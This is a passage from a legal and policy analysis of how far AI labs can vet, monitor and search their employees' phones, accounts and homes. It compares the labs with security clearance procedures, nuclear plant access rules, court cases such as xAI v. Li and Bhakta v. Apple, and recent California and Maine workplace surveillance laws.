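The government has written down its limits most clearly for social media. In SEAD 5, published as ODNI's *Collection, Use, and Retention of Publicly Available Social Media Information* (2016), James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, allowed agencies to look at public posts but did not require them to. Investigators may do so only after the person under investigation has signed a release that discloses it. They may not ask for passwords, ask the person to log in to a private account, send a friend request to get past privacy settings, or enlist someone else to do it. They may not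 pursue information about other people unless there is a national security concern or a crime they have to report, and they may not take action against anyone based solely on an unverified post. ODNI's *DNI Clapper Signs New Policy on Social Media for Federal Background Investigations* (2016) presented these rules as restrictions on the government's reach into private life.

However, SEAD 5 has a large gap. Its definition of "publicly available" includes social media information that anyone can get by subscription or purchase, so the limit depends on whether information is for sale, not on how sensitive it is. The benefits of the checks were also uncertain when the rules came out. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out in *Using Social Media in Background Investigations* (2016) that the checks would catch only people who publicly advertised their misconduct.

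Routine vetting does not include copying a holder's phone, reading private messages or searching a home. Investigators who suspect a crime can ask a judge for a warrant, and SEAD 5 does not rule out other lawful investigations. Under a 1994 statute, holders consent in advance to let investigators obtain their financial, credit and foreign travel records while they have access and for three years afterwards. But, as with Leila's phone, investigators need a specific reason beyond the person's job title to get records from a bank or credit agency under that statute. Examples include credible information that the person is passing secrets to a foreign power, or signs of unexplained wealth.

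Separately from continuous vetting, the government closely monitors what people do on its classified networks. An executive order of 2011 and the minimum standards that followed require agencies to do this. A 2014 directive for national security systems lists methods that include recording keystrokes, capturing screens, copying files, and reading the full content of email and chat. Users see a notice when they log in that they should expect no privacy. This monitoring usually doesn't cover personal phones, since staff leave them in lockers outside the rooms where they handle the most sensitive material.

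All of that belongs on rung 1. The clearance system's most intrusive tools stay on equipment that the government owns. Outside work, the government relies on records and on what clearance holders tell it. The system is therefore not general permission to watch people, though defenders of deep reach at AI labs sometimes treat it that way. A lab that recorded less on its own servers than the government does on classified networks, yet wanted to look into employees' phones, would be doing the opposite of what the government does.

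### Challenging a decision

A cleared person who gets into trouble has a right to a process, although it varies between agencies. For contractor staff in defence work it usually has four stages:

1. The government sends a statement of reasons, which sets out its concerns under the SEAD 4 guidelines.
2. The person answers each allegation in writing and can ask for a hearing.
3. An administrative judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals hears the case. The person can bring a lawyer at their own expense, call witnesses and question the government's.
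4. Either side can appeal to a board of three judges, which looks for errors in the decision and takes no new evidence.

William Greene, an engineer and executive at a defence supplier, lost his clearance and then his job because of statements from informants he never got to question. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court ruled that neither Congress nor the president had authorised such a procedure, and President Eisenhower responded with an order that gave contractors' employees a hearing. The case fits the labs fairly well because Greene worked for a private company and his career in the industry depended on evidence he could not test.

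A 1995 executive order sets the minimum for everyone. It includes a written explanation as detailed as national security allows, access to documents, a chance to reply and appear in person, and an appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of whom must come from outside the security field. An agency head can withhold a procedure on national security grounds. (A 2012 presidential directive also forbids agencies to take away a clearance in retaliation for a protected disclosure.)

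The process can harm employees before anyone reaches a decision. Jamison reports that unresolved alerts have kept some contractors' employees from moving to new posts. An agency can also suspend access while it investigates, and an employee whose job requires a clearance may then have no work to do.

Courts offer little help after a clearance is denied, largely because of *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan was a labourer at a submarine base in Washington state. The Navy refused him a clearance over past criminal convictions, some of which he had not disclosed, and a drinking problem, then dismissed him because his job required one. By five votes to three, the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the Navy's reasons for refusing the clearance. The board could review whether the job required a clearance, whether the Navy had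 followed its procedures, and whether Egan could feasibly have moved to another post. The majority reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance and that the president's authority over national security information leaves the judgement to the executive branch. Later that year the court allowed a dismissed CIA employee to bring constitutional claims, so some legal challenges remain possible.

A lab can't rely on *Egan*, because it has no presidential authority to protect, so its employees could sue over a mistaken vetting decision in the ordinary way. But most American employment is "at will", which means that a company can dismiss someone for any reason the law doesn't forbid, and the law usually doesn't forbid dismissing someone over a mistaken doubt about their loyalty. A cleared contractor is probably better off than a lab employee. The contractor gets a hearing on whether the allegations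 are true, though hardly any review by a court, while the employee can go to court but may find that the truth of the allegations doesn't matter legally.

### When the Constitution protects private staff

The Supreme Court considered background checks on contractors' staff in *NASA v. Nelson*. The plaintiffs worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology runs for the government. FaegreBD's *Supreme Court Decides National Aeronautics and Space Administration v. Nelson* explains that the laboratory had hired them without government background checks. After the 9/11 Commission recommended uniform identification standards, the government told them to fill in a standard form that asked about recent drug use, and to sign a release. They objected to a question about drug treatment or counselling and to open-ended questions sent to their references. An appeals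 court in California sided with them.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0 on 19 January 2011, with Justice Elena Kagan not taking part, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Aeronautics and Space Administration v. Nelson*. In the Court's opinion, *NASA v. Nelson*, Justice Samuel Alito assumed without deciding that the Constitution protects some privacy interest in personal information, but held that the government could still ask reasonable questions of this kind. He wrote that it did not have to prove its questions were necessary or choose the least intrusive ones. The Supreme Court of California had reached a similar conclusion about a private organisation in *Hill*.

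*Nelson* gives a lab limited support. It shows that a court can accept new questions for people who have worked somewhere for years. But Alito relied on the government's interest in managing its own operations and on the Privacy Act's protections against public disclosure. That act binds federal agencies. If a private lab asks its staff about drug treatment, no equivalent law keeps the answers from, say, a new owner of the company. The government also did not ask to copy anyone's phone, so the case does not support checks on rung 5.

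*Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) addressed when a search by a private company counts as a search by the government. Federal railway regulators had responded to a series of accidents linked to alcohol and drugs by requiring private railways to test crews' blood and urine after serious crashes. They also permitted, but did not require, breath and urine tests after certain safety violations. Railway unions argued that both kinds of testing violated the Fourth Amendment.

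The Fourth Amendment clearly applied to the compulsory tests, since the railways were acting on the government's orders. The court held that it also covered the optional tests, because the government had overridden state laws and union agreements that might have prevented them, made clear that it wanted them, and given itself a right to the results. Workers who refused had to leave their safety duties. The court then upheld the tests by seven votes to two, reasoning that crews in a heavily regulated industry expected less privacy and that an impaired driver could kill many people before a supervisor noticed anything.

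Whether the Fourth Amendment protects AI lab employees depends on how the government gets involved. If Congress ordered labs to search the phones of staff with access to model weights, the amendment would apply under *Skinner*, and courts would have to decide whether the searches were reasonable. If a lab adopted the same rule by itself, perhaps after reading RAND's benchmarks, the amendment would not apply. The law is less clear if officials privately urge labs to vet their staff and ask for the names of anyone who looks suspicious. An employee could argue that this was encouragement of the kind in *Skinner*, but might struggle to prove it. Informal cooperation between labs and agencies may thus leave staff with weaker protection than a strict law would.

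### Private nuclear plants

The nearest match to a frontier lab is probably a commercial nuclear power station, which belongs to a private company, holds something that could do great harm to outsiders, and employs people who could sabotage it. eCFR's *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* sets out the federal rules on who may enter a station's sensitive areas without an escort. The rules apply to people with that access, people who could affect safety or security electronically (even from a distance), guards, and the officials who decide on everyone else's access.

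The operator has to carry out these checks before it grants access:

- identity, employment history and the person's full credit history;
- a criminal record check based on fingerprints;
- references, but never from a close relative or anyone in the person's household;
- a standardised psychological test, followed by an interview with a psychologist or psychiatrist if the scores raise concerns or the job is critical to safety.

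Afterwards, staff must report their own arrests and court cases, except for minor matters such as parking fines. Everyone with access takes yearly training in spotting worrying behaviour and must report any concerns about colleagues. The reviewing official then reassesses the colleague's access and must withdraw it during an investigation if there is reason to doubt the colleague's reliability.

Some of this goes further than the clearance system. A psychological test for every applicant is a serious intrusion, and a psychologist who discovers a relevant medical condition must make sure the operator is told. In other respects the rules require less. They don't tell operators to approve private holidays or keep lists of foreign friends, and they don't cover private phones or social media accounts. They also exclude spouses and children from the reference checks.

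A nuclear operator can't begin checks without signed consent, and it must tell applicants that they can review what it collects and correct mistakes. Applicants can withdraw consent at any time, although checks already under way will continue. But refusing consent is enough to lose access, withdrawing it ends the application, and other nuclear operators can see that someone withdrew. This consent is hardly free under the European regulators' test. Asking for it informs people of what will happen to them, but the legal basis for the checks is the public safety rule. Applicants who are turned down are told why, can provide more information, and get an impartial review, though by the company's own management.

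The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (June 2026) proposes loosening the agency's security rules by replacing detailed instructions with performance targets in several areas, including access authorisation. Companies would have more freedom over how they meet the targets. That might spare employees some pointless checks, but employees can also see from detailed rules exactly what their employer may ask for. Without those details, more would depend on each company's restraint, as it already does at the labs.

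### What a lab cannot copy

A lab can easily copy the clearance questionnaire, but it lacks the legal authority behind it. Clearance checks rest on statutes and presidential orders, and nuclear operators can have the FBI check fingerprints because Congress requires it. A lab has only its contracts with its staff, which are subject to ordinary employment and privacy law. It also cannot sponsor everyone for a clearance, because an agency must need the person to see classified information, and model weights that a company trained for its own products are normally not classified.

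The government also limits clearances to US citizens, with rare exceptions, and Thiergart described a very high proportion of the labs' technical staff as foreign. A lab that used the government's model unchanged would exclude many of its researchers.

Labs also lack the government's records. A company can buy credit reports and court files, but it can't search terrorism databases, border records or the government's financial data. The state can check a travel report against border records without seeing the traveller's phone. A lab that wants the same certainty has to ask employees for tickets, bank statements or location data, which could include private material that the clearance system leaves alone. The lab would do better to accept less certainty than to collect that material.

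The clearance system also separates the employer from the judge, at least for contractor staff. The company has to report adverse information, but a government agency decides what it means. Jamison reports that one contractor's head of security had to ask DCSA to let company security officers help resolve alerts. At a lab, the same company would collect the information, judge it and do the firing. A lab could still adopt similar protections. It could give written reasons for its decisions and let people correct their files, or hire an outside arbitrator and agree to accept the result.

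Congress could supply much of the rest by treating labs like nuclear plants. Labs would get access to federal criminal records, and in exchange the law would set fixed limits on what they may check and require them to hear appeals. Staff might well dislike this, since it would make some checks compulsory. But under *Skinner* they could then challenge compulsory searches as unreasonable under the Fourth Amendment, which they cannot do when a company searches on its own initiative.

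## Employees' own phones, laptops and online accounts

A lab that searches an employee's phone on its own initiative doesn't have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment, but it can still break several federal and state statutes. Which ones matter depends on what the lab does. Company policies often put four quite different practices under one heading, such as "bring your own device":

- Monitoring software on the employee's own phone or laptop records what they do there.
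- A work profile is a separate compartment on the device for work apps and files. The employer controls the compartment and can't see the rest.
- Reading private accounts means opening the employee's own email, cloud storage or chats, from whatever machine.
- Inspection means asking for the device itself, to look through it or copy it.

A work profile belongs on rung 2 of the ladder of reach. The other three are on rung 5, or get there easily.

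### Monitoring software and the xAI tutors

The federal Wiretap Act forbids intercepting a call, email or message without consent. The federal appeals court for California ruled in *Konop v. Hawaiian Airlines* (2002) that interception means capturing a message in transit. Software that logs a chat as it arrives may therefore break the Act, but software that copies last week's chats from the disk doesn't. Consent from one side of the conversation is enough, so an employee who accepts the software largely removes the Act's protection for everyone who writes to them. California's penal code requires everyone taking part to agree before anyone records a confidential call or reads a message in transit. A friend who didn't know about the software might therefore have a claim against the lab, though it is unsettled how far these 1967 provisions cover modern monitoring tools.

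The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, forbids access to a computer without authorisation. An employer can violate it by secretly putting software on an employee's laptop, or by accessing the laptop again after the employee has withdrawn permission. But the person suing must usually show a loss of at least $5,000, and courts mostly count the cost of investigating and repairing the damage, not the loss of privacy. The Act's protection of employers is also limited, because the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that someone entitled to open a file doesn't violate the Act by opening it for a bad reason. If a researcher with permission to read a lab's code copies it for a rival, the lab has to rely mainly on trade-secret law and its contracts.

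These statutes do little for an employee who agrees to the software because the boss insists. In July 2025 xAI told workers who train its chatbot Grok, and who had not yet received a company computer, to install a tracking program called Hubstaff on their own laptops by 11 July, according to People Matters, a human-resources news site summarising a Business Insider investigation. Hubstaff can record which websites and applications someone uses, take screenshots, and measure mouse and keyboard activity.

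Tutors objected. People Matters reports at least one resignation, while *Musk's AI firm U-turns on personal device monitoring policy* (Stephens, 2025) reports a threat to resign. After Business Insider asked for comment, xAI told tutors who had requested a company laptop that they could wait for it to arrive instead of running the tracking on their own machines. This was only a partial retreat, because xAI kept the tracking itself.

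The episode is a poor precedent for security monitoring, since xAI wanted to see how tutors spent their working hours. It is also an unusually clear failure of the necessity test, because company laptops would have served just as well and xAI was already handing them out. The order may also have obliged xAI to reimburse tutors. Section 2802 of California's Labor Code requires employers to cover employees' necessary work expenses. In 2014 a state appeals court applied it to personal phones that staff had to use for work calls, and held that the employer owed a reasonable share of the bill even if the calls cost the employee nothing extra. The same reasoning seems to cover laptops.

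Such software can also be a security risk. In *Your boss's monitoring app didn't just watch you* (Bussewitz, 2026), the Associated Press describes how researchers at Vanderbilt, Northeastern and Berkeley tested nine common monitoring platforms, including Hubstaff. They set up the platforms as an employer, then logged in as a worker to capture what the apps sent out. All nine passed identifying details such as names and email addresses to outside companies. Together, they also sent data such as device information and browsing activity to 145 outside domains, including one belonging to the Russian search company Yandex. A third of the platforms could track a worker's precise location in the background or off the clock. A lab worried about foreign intelligence services has little reason to install such a program on its researchers' phones.

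Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a non-profit that helps workers organise, told Bussewitz that employers tend to test their more intrusive tools on the workers with the least power. That fits xAI, which started with tutors rather than its highly paid researchers, who could have found another job within weeks.

Using only company machines doesn't remove every problem. *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a tracking programme on the work computers of Meta's US staff. Two months later, Meta paused it after an internal leak exposed sensitive staff information across the company, according to *Meta pauses mandatory AI training program that tracked employee keystrokes* (Uko, 2026). But the work computers held personal files, such as family photos, only if employees had put them there.

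### Work profiles

Android's work profile and Apple's User Enrollment keep an employer's data on a personal phone separate from the owner's. The employer can require a passcode, add and remove work apps, and erase the work data when the employee leaves. It can't list personal apps, read personal messages or wipe the whole phone.

Older arrangements put the entire device under management. The employer can then often see every app on the phone, perhaps including one for a pregnancy or a gambling problem, and can erase everything. In 2013 a Texas house builder wiped the iPhone of Saman Rajaee, who had just resigned, deleting his personal data along with its own. He sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the Stored Communications Act, and lost. The court found that losing files such as family photos was not the kind of loss the first act counts, and that the second did not cover data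 stored on a phone. The law therefore gives weak protection after a wipe, and employees do better to ask beforehand which kind of management the company uses.

A work profile is about the least a lab can ask of someone who wants company email on a private phone, but it doesn't make the phone safe. Spyware that controls the operating system may see both the work and personal compartments, and the employer can't inspect the personal side to find it. For closely held research, it is better to keep personal devices out altogether, as RAND's ISL3 level does. The lab can issue a second phone and a laptop to everyone who needs them, which costs very little compared with a researcher's salary.

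### Reading private accounts

The Stored Communications Act forbids intentionally accessing, without authorisation, a facility that provides an electronic communication service and thereby obtaining messages in "electronic storage". In practice, this protects the mailbox on Google's server but mostly not the copy on a laptop or phone, as the court held in Rajaee. The service provider may look at what it stores, so an employer can read mail on its own system. A user can also authorise others to access their messages.

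Sandi Lazette, the plaintiff in *Lazette v. Kulmatycki* (2013), used a BlackBerry owned by her employer, Verizon Wireless, for both work and her personal Gmail. When she left in 2010, she returned the phone, believing she had removed the Gmail account. She hadn't, and according to her complaint, her former supervisor read 48,000 of her emails over the next 18 months and passed on what he learned. The defendants argued that she had in effect consented by leaving the account open. The federal court in Ohio rejected this argument because carelessness is not permission. It also rejected the idea that owning the phone gave the company a right to access her Gmail.

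But the judge let her claim under the Act go ahead only for emails she had not yet opened. On that court's reading, an email the recipient has read and simply left on the server is no longer in electronic storage. The appeals court for California reads the Act more broadly and protects many opened emails, so an employee of a San Francisco lab is probably better off than Lazette was.

A lab may not be able to rely on an employee's consent to open a personal account if the employee felt pressured to give it. In *Pietrylo v. Hillstone Restaurant Group* (2009), managers at a New Jersey restaurant asked a hostess for her login so they could read a private MySpace group where staff complained about work. She gave it because she thought she would get into trouble otherwise. A jury found that the managers had broken the Stored Communications Act, and the judge let the verdict stand, though the damages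 were small.

In *Stengart v. Loving Care Agency* (2010), New Jersey's highest court protected an employee's emails because they were to her lawyer. Marina Stengart, a nursing manager, had used her work laptop and a personal Yahoo account to write to the lawyer about a discrimination suit she was planning against the company. After she left and returned the laptop, the company had it copied, found the emails among web pages that the browser had saved automatically, and gave them to its lawyers, who read them. The court held that she could reasonably expect the messages to stay private, and that the company's lawyers had broken professional rules by using them. It added that even a clear policy letting the company read such emails would be unenforceable.

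A California appeals court reached the opposite result in *Holmes v. Petrovich Development* (2011), where an employee had written to her lawyer from her company email account. The company had warned staff that it might read their company email, so she lost the privilege that normally protects messages to a lawyer. An employee has a strong claim to privacy in a personal email account, even on a work computer, but can't count on it in a work account.

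California goes further in section 980 of the Labor Code, in force since 2013. An employer may not require or request that employees or applicants hand over a username or password for their personal social media, open it in the employer's presence, or reveal its contents. (Investigators vetting cleared government staff may not ask for passwords either.) The section defines "social media" to include email, text messages, photos, and online services and accounts in general, so it covers most of what an employer would want from a private phone.

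Under one large exception, an employer can ask an employee to divulge material that it reasonably believes is relevant to an investigation of misconduct or lawbreaking, and may use it only for that investigation. The exception covers the relevant content but not the password. A California lab investigating a leak can thus ask Leila, the researcher with debts and a brother abroad, for her messages to a particular journalist. It can't justify asking all staff for their phones twice a year by calling it an investigation. xAI's software also looks doubtful under the section, at least for tutors in California, since a screenshot of a private laptop can easily include a private inbox.

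European law protects some privacy even on the employer's own machine. In *Libert v. France* (2018), the French state railway, SNCF, had searched a suspended employee's office computer, found forged certificates and over 1,500 pornographic files, and dismissed him. Under French law, an employer may open files marked as private only if the employee is present or has been called in, unless there is a serious risk or exceptional circumstance. Libert had named his drive "personal data", but SNCF's rules required the word "private", and the French courts held that his label was not enough. The European Court of Human Rights accepted this and found no violation.

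Libert lost because of how he had labelled his files, which seems harsh, but the court approved a system in which labels can protect files. A lab with an office in Paris can't open a folder marked private merely because it owns the disk. Devices that employees own call for even more care. WP29, the former group of European regulators, wrote in 2017 that an employer who lets staff work on their own devices should not scan parts presumably used only privately, such as the photo folder.

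### *Bhakta v. Apple*

Some companies make the phones and cloud accounts that their employees use privately, so it is harder to say where the employer's systems end. Amar Bhakta, who works on advertising technology at Apple, sued the company in a California state court in December 2024. *Employee lawsuit accuses Apple of spying on its workers* (Albergotti, 2024) broke the story. Apple told Reuters that the claims lack merit (Wiessner).

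Bhakta (2024), in *PAGA Complaint*, alleges that a private phone comes under Apple's control in stages:

1. Staff must use Apple devices for work, and Apple limits personal use of the iPhones it issues. Most people therefore use their own.
2. Apple installs an electronic SIM card, a private network connection or both. From then on it classes the phone as "Apple-managed".
3. Each device takes only one primary iCloud account, and staff need iCloud for Apple's work tools. The employee's personal account, which may hold photos, messages, health data and passwords, becomes linked to their work.
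4. An Apple policy that he quotes says any data stored on a managed device is "subject to search by Apple".

He says another policy requires Apple to know the physical location of every device it owns or manages. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *A current Apple employee is suing the company*, notes that an iCloud account can also connect to devices belonging to the employee's family, so the claimed right of search would extend to people who don't work for Apple.

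Bhakta relies on the Labor Code and on a law that lets an employee claim penalties on the state's behalf, with 35 per cent going to the employee's side. If he had sued over the intrusion itself, he would have faced the test in *Hill*, which requires a serious invasion of privacy. California forbids employers to make staff buy from them, and Bhakta argues, inventively, that Apple does this by making its workers remain iCloud customers and pay with their personal data. He also cites the duty to reimburse expenses, since Apple doesn't pay for its use of his iCloud account, and a ban on making people sign terms that the employer knows are unlawful.

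Apple has some good replies. Bhakta admits that the company offered him a work iPhone, though he says he would have had to carry it everywhere and it would have reported his location. He also quotes a policy in which Apple says it will not look at personal data in staff iCloud accounts, but he says exceptions in other documents are so broad that the promise is deceptive. He does not describe any occasion when Apple's security staff went through his photos or messages. He is suing over what the policies would allow, and a court may find that less serious than an actual search.

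Albergotti found no evidence that Apple takes an interest in employees' private lives except when it suspects a leak or theft, but he also observed that staff can't know when the company is looking. Those who believe the policy will therefore behave as though Apple reads everything. A lab that copies standard wording into its handbook, such as a general right to "search any data on a managed device", would claim far more access than its security team is likely to need. It could instead promise never to open personal accounts or the personal side of a phone without the employee's agreement or a court order, and configure its software to prevent access without one of these.

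### California's privacy rights and the laws of 2026

Employees in California can find out some of what their employer has collected about them. The California Consumer Privacy Act has applied fully to employees since January 2023 and covers larger businesses, including the big labs. *AB 1331 (Elhawary)* (California Senate Judiciary Committee, 2025), an analysis of a bill on workplace surveillance, sets out the main rights. A business must say what it collects, why, and how long it will keep it, and can't use the data for an incompatible new purpose without telling people. If employees ask, it must give them the specific pieces of information it holds about them. They can also ask it to delete what it collected from them, but it may refuse where it reasonably needs the data for security.

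All California residents have these rights, so if a lab copies Leila's phone, her husband can ask what the lab holds about him. He would have no such right over a continuous-vetting file. The Act's main weakness is enforcement, because individuals can sue only over certain data breaches and must otherwise rely on the state's attorney general or privacy agency to act.

Legislators have tried to go further, with limited success. In 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have regulated automated decisions about workers (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). On 30 September 2026 he signed a group of workplace bills. His office announced in *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) that employers may no longer rely solely on AI to discipline or dismiss someone. If a lab's insider-risk program flagged an employee,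 a person would then have to review the case before the lab disciplined or dismissed them.

The two new acts on surveillance do much less than their titles suggest:

- AB 1331, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026), forbids employers to monitor staff in workplace bathrooms. Employees may leave tracking tools outside the door, with exceptions for things like entry badges that don't record sound or video.
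- AB 1883 forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools to infer someone's emotional state or to collect data from their nervous system. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) expressly leaves other monitoring alone.

Each act sets a penalty of up to $500 per violation. Both exempt certain defence and aviation work where a federal law or contract makes the monitoring reasonably necessary, so a lab with a Pentagon contract could be exempt for that work but not for its other products.

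The July 2025 version of AB 1331 was much stronger than the final act. It covered locker rooms, break rooms and cafeterias, and it gave workers the right to leave surveillance tools behind when they were off duty. Industry groups including the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, partly because they wanted to keep reviewing security video for theft and harassment. The bill became law without the off-duty right. In April 2026 the Assembly's privacy committee noted in its analysis *AB 1883 (Bryan)* (2026) that employers watch workers both during and after working hours. Neither act, however, deals with the hours after work. A tracking app on a private phone is a "workplace surveillance tool" under AB 1331, but the act restricts it only in the bathroom.

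AB 1883 could affect labs more than its sponsors probably expected. Some insider-risk products scan messages for signs of anger or disaffection, on the theory that unhappy staff are more likely to steal. If such a product uses AI to guess employees' feelings, a California lab could not lawfully use it on ordinary commercial work, even on the lab's own chat system.

### Asking for the phone

Most American employers may ask to inspect an employee's phone, and may dismiss someone who refuses, unless a statute such as section 980 forbids it. Apple's shops used to search employees' bags as they left and check that any Apple product they carried was their own. Workers sued because Apple didn't pay them for the wait, which could last 45 minutes. They won in the Supreme Court of California in 2020, and *Apple didn't want to pay hourly workers for the time spent searching their bags* (Hearing, 2022)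 reports that Apple settled for $30.5 million. The case was about wages, and Apple checked who owned a device, not what was on it. But the ruling means that a lab has to pay hourly workers in California for time spent queuing for mandatory inspections.

Banks have gone much further. US securities firms must keep copies of communications about their business, usually for three years, so that regulators can look for fraud. By the late 2010s many traders and bankers had moved some of their work to WhatsApp and text messages on private phones, where their firms kept no record. In December 2021 JPMorgan's securities business agreed to pay $200 million to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. In September 2022 more Wall Street firms agreed to pay a total of more than $1.8 billion.

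The SEC investigated by having firms gather messages from the personal devices of a sample of their staff, from junior bankers to senior ones. Some banks punished their own people afterwards, and Morgan Stanley reportedly took penalties out of employees' pay. This is a better precedent for a lab than anything in Apple's handbook, for several reasons:

- The firms had a legal duty to keep these particular messages.
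- Regulators already had good evidence that staff were breaking the rule.
- The reviewers wanted business messages, and had no official interest in the rest.
- The review was a response to a known failure, and the firms did not make it a permanent programme.

Even so, nobody can find the business messages on a phone without looking through some of the others. The messages were exchanged with clients, spouses and friends, and bankers whose careers depended on cooperating had little real choice about allowing the search.

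A lab has no duty comparable to the banks' to archive what its researchers say to each other, so it lacks the main justification for demanding their phones. It can still copy the banks' solution. Many banks banned business talk on ordinary apps and gave staff approved tools that archive work messages separately. If a lab's researchers discuss unpublished training methods on Signal, it should first ask whether it has given them anything as quick and convenient to use. Letting the habit grow and then demanding the phones penalizes staff for the lab's own neglect.

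### When a court orders the inspection

A lab that suspects an employee of theft can ask a judge for their devices. xAI did so on 28 August 2025, when it sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in federal court in San Francisco. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accused him of breach of contract, theft of trade secrets, computer misuse and fraud. Reuters' *Musk's xAI wins early order blocking engineer from sharing tech with OpenAI* (2025) reports xAI's claims that Li had taken secrets to a new job at OpenAI and had sold about $7 million of xAI stock before leaving.

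Judge Rita Lin issued a temporary order five days later, on 2 September. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) reached further into a private life than anything the clearance system does routinely. Within three business days Li had to:

- surrender his personal phones, computers and online accounts, such as Gmail and iCloud, for up to 14 days, so that examiners could find and delete xAI's confidential information;
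- hand over the passwords and security codes, and help reset any he had forgotten;
- list in writing every place where he had kept xAI's information.

He could not delete anything in the meantime. He also could not do generative AI work for OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI confirmed that its information was gone.

The judge also limited the order to devices and accounts that Li had created or used since joining xAI, and he could buy new ones. If he claimed that some material was confidential between him and his lawyer, he could have an outside firm copy the devices and remove it first. He could also object that complying would force him to incriminate himself. This was a real concern, because Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that he also faced a criminal investigation. The order would expire on 7 October unless the parties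 or the court extended it.

Li's lawyer conceded at the hearing that there would be an order, so the judge never had to rule on a full challenge to its breadth. It would therefore be a mistake to treat its terms as the standard. The date limit excluded little, since nearly everyone who joined a company in 2024 has used their old Gmail account since then. Apart from the rule on lawyers, nothing in the order protected the people who had written to Li, so his relatives' messages would be handed over with the phone.

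Other courts have worked out gentler methods. In *Playboy Enterprises v. Welles* (1999), a federal court in San Diego set up a sequence that lawyers still use in various forms:

1. An independent expert, answerable to the court, copies the disk.
2. The expert gives the copy to the owner's lawyer and not to the other side.
3. The lawyer removes private and privileged material, and passes on only what is relevant.

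Employers can accept restrictions like these. In a 2025 case before the U.S. District Court in Maine, Covetrus, an animal-health company, wanted its information purged from a former employee's devices and email, and said it expected any examination to protect his personal information. Judges also want a reason for a search. In *John B. v. Goetz* (2008), a federal appeals court held that mere doubt about whether an opponent has handed over everything doesn't justify copying their computers.

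Evidence about one person doesn't extend to their colleagues or new employer. xAI brought a separate suit accusing OpenAI of poaching its staff and encouraging them to steal secrets. Judge Lin, who had ordered Li to hand over his phone, dismissed it in February 2026 and again, permanently, in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports her reasoning that asking new recruits about their past work is not the same as encouraging them to steal secrets.

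Disputes of this kind are becoming common. Apple sued OpenAI and two former employees in July 2026, and in August it said that at least 11 more people had kept or used its information when they left for OpenAI (Law360, *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*). In October a judge allowed part of the early evidence-gathering Apple had asked for, including depositions of three people (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit*). Days later OpenAI accused a former employee of taking more than 100 secret files to Apple (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI claims ex-employee took 100-plus secret files to Apple*). None of these allegations had been proved when they were reported, but they make it hard to argue that the danger is imaginary.

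A judge ordered Li to surrender his devices five days after xAI sued, which weakens the case for searching phones in advance, because a company doesn't need a standing right to inspect every phone to reach a suspect's. Li had three more business days to comply and could object that doing so would incriminate him, and someone could copy a file to a buyer or wipe a laptop in much less time than that. But a lab that examined every phone twice a year would usually discover a theft months late, while it might spot the theft in its server logs the same night.

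A lab that wants an employee's phone during an investigation could also adopt the *Welles* sequence voluntarily. It would pay for an examiner Leila accepts, and her lawyer would see the results before anyone at the company. If she still says no, the lab should have to persuade a judge, and it should not treat her refusal as proof of guilt.

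## The home and remote work

The law protects houses more strongly than phones, even though phones hold more private information than most houses do. The Fourth Amendment explicitly protects "houses" from unreasonable government searches, and the European Convention on Human Rights lists the home alongside private life, family life and correspondence. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that federal agents conducted a Fourth Amendment search when they pointed a heat sensor at a house from a parked car to find out whether someone was growing marijuana under hot lamps.

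The usual justification for limiting an employer's reach into the home is that people need one place where nobody is recording what they do. Employees also often share their homes with a spouse, child or flatmate who has no contract with the company.

Remote work blurs the line between workplace and home because the employee brings home the company's laptop, with its camera and microphone. A company owns its office and decides who comes in, but in an employee's home it owns only the laptop and may reasonably worry about a flatmate reading the screen. Some employers may try to resolve this by defining home offices as company premises, as Bhakta's suit alleges Apple does. That definition would move a camera in an employee's spare bedroom from rung 6 of the ladder of reach to rung 1 without changing what it films.

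### Maine's surveillance law

Connecticut, Delaware and New York require employers to tell staff about electronic monitoring. Maine also restricts the monitoring itself, which Gilligan, Silver and colleagues, in *Maine Joins Three Northeastern States in Regulating Workplace Electronic Monitoring*, call unusual. The law, 26 MRSA 620-A, passed without the governor's signature on 11 January 2026. It took effect on 29 July, according to Storey, a Maine employment lawyer. Verrill's *What Maine's New Employer Surveillance Law Means for Maine Employers* (2026) goes through it by subsection:

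- **Definition.** "Employer surveillance" means monitoring an employee through an electronic device or system. It leaves out cameras used "for security or safety purposes" and GPS tracking on the employer's own vehicles.
- **Notice (subsection 2).** An employer must tell employees before the surveillance starts.
- **The home (subsection 3).** An employer may not use audiovisual monitoring as a means of surveillance in an employee's residence or personal vehicle, or on the employee's property, unless it requires the monitoring for the duties of the job.
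- **Personal devices (subsection 4).** Employees may decline to install apps that collect or transmit data on their own devices.
- **Repeat notice (subsection 5).** Current staff must get written notice every calendar year, and applicants must hear about the surveillance during the interview process.

The law covers public and private employers of every size, and it probably covers anyone who works remotely from Maine for a company elsewhere. It exempts some care work in people's homes.

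Subsection 4 would have let a Maine tutor at xAI refuse to put Hubstaff on a private laptop. But Gilligan and colleagues doubt that workers can refuse without consequences, since the law doesn't expressly require an employer to let someone who declines security software use a personal device for work. Barring the personal device seems fair if the company supplies one instead. The Maine Department of Labor's workplace poster, *Maine Employer Surveillance* (2026), states that employers may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise workers for asserting their rights under the law.

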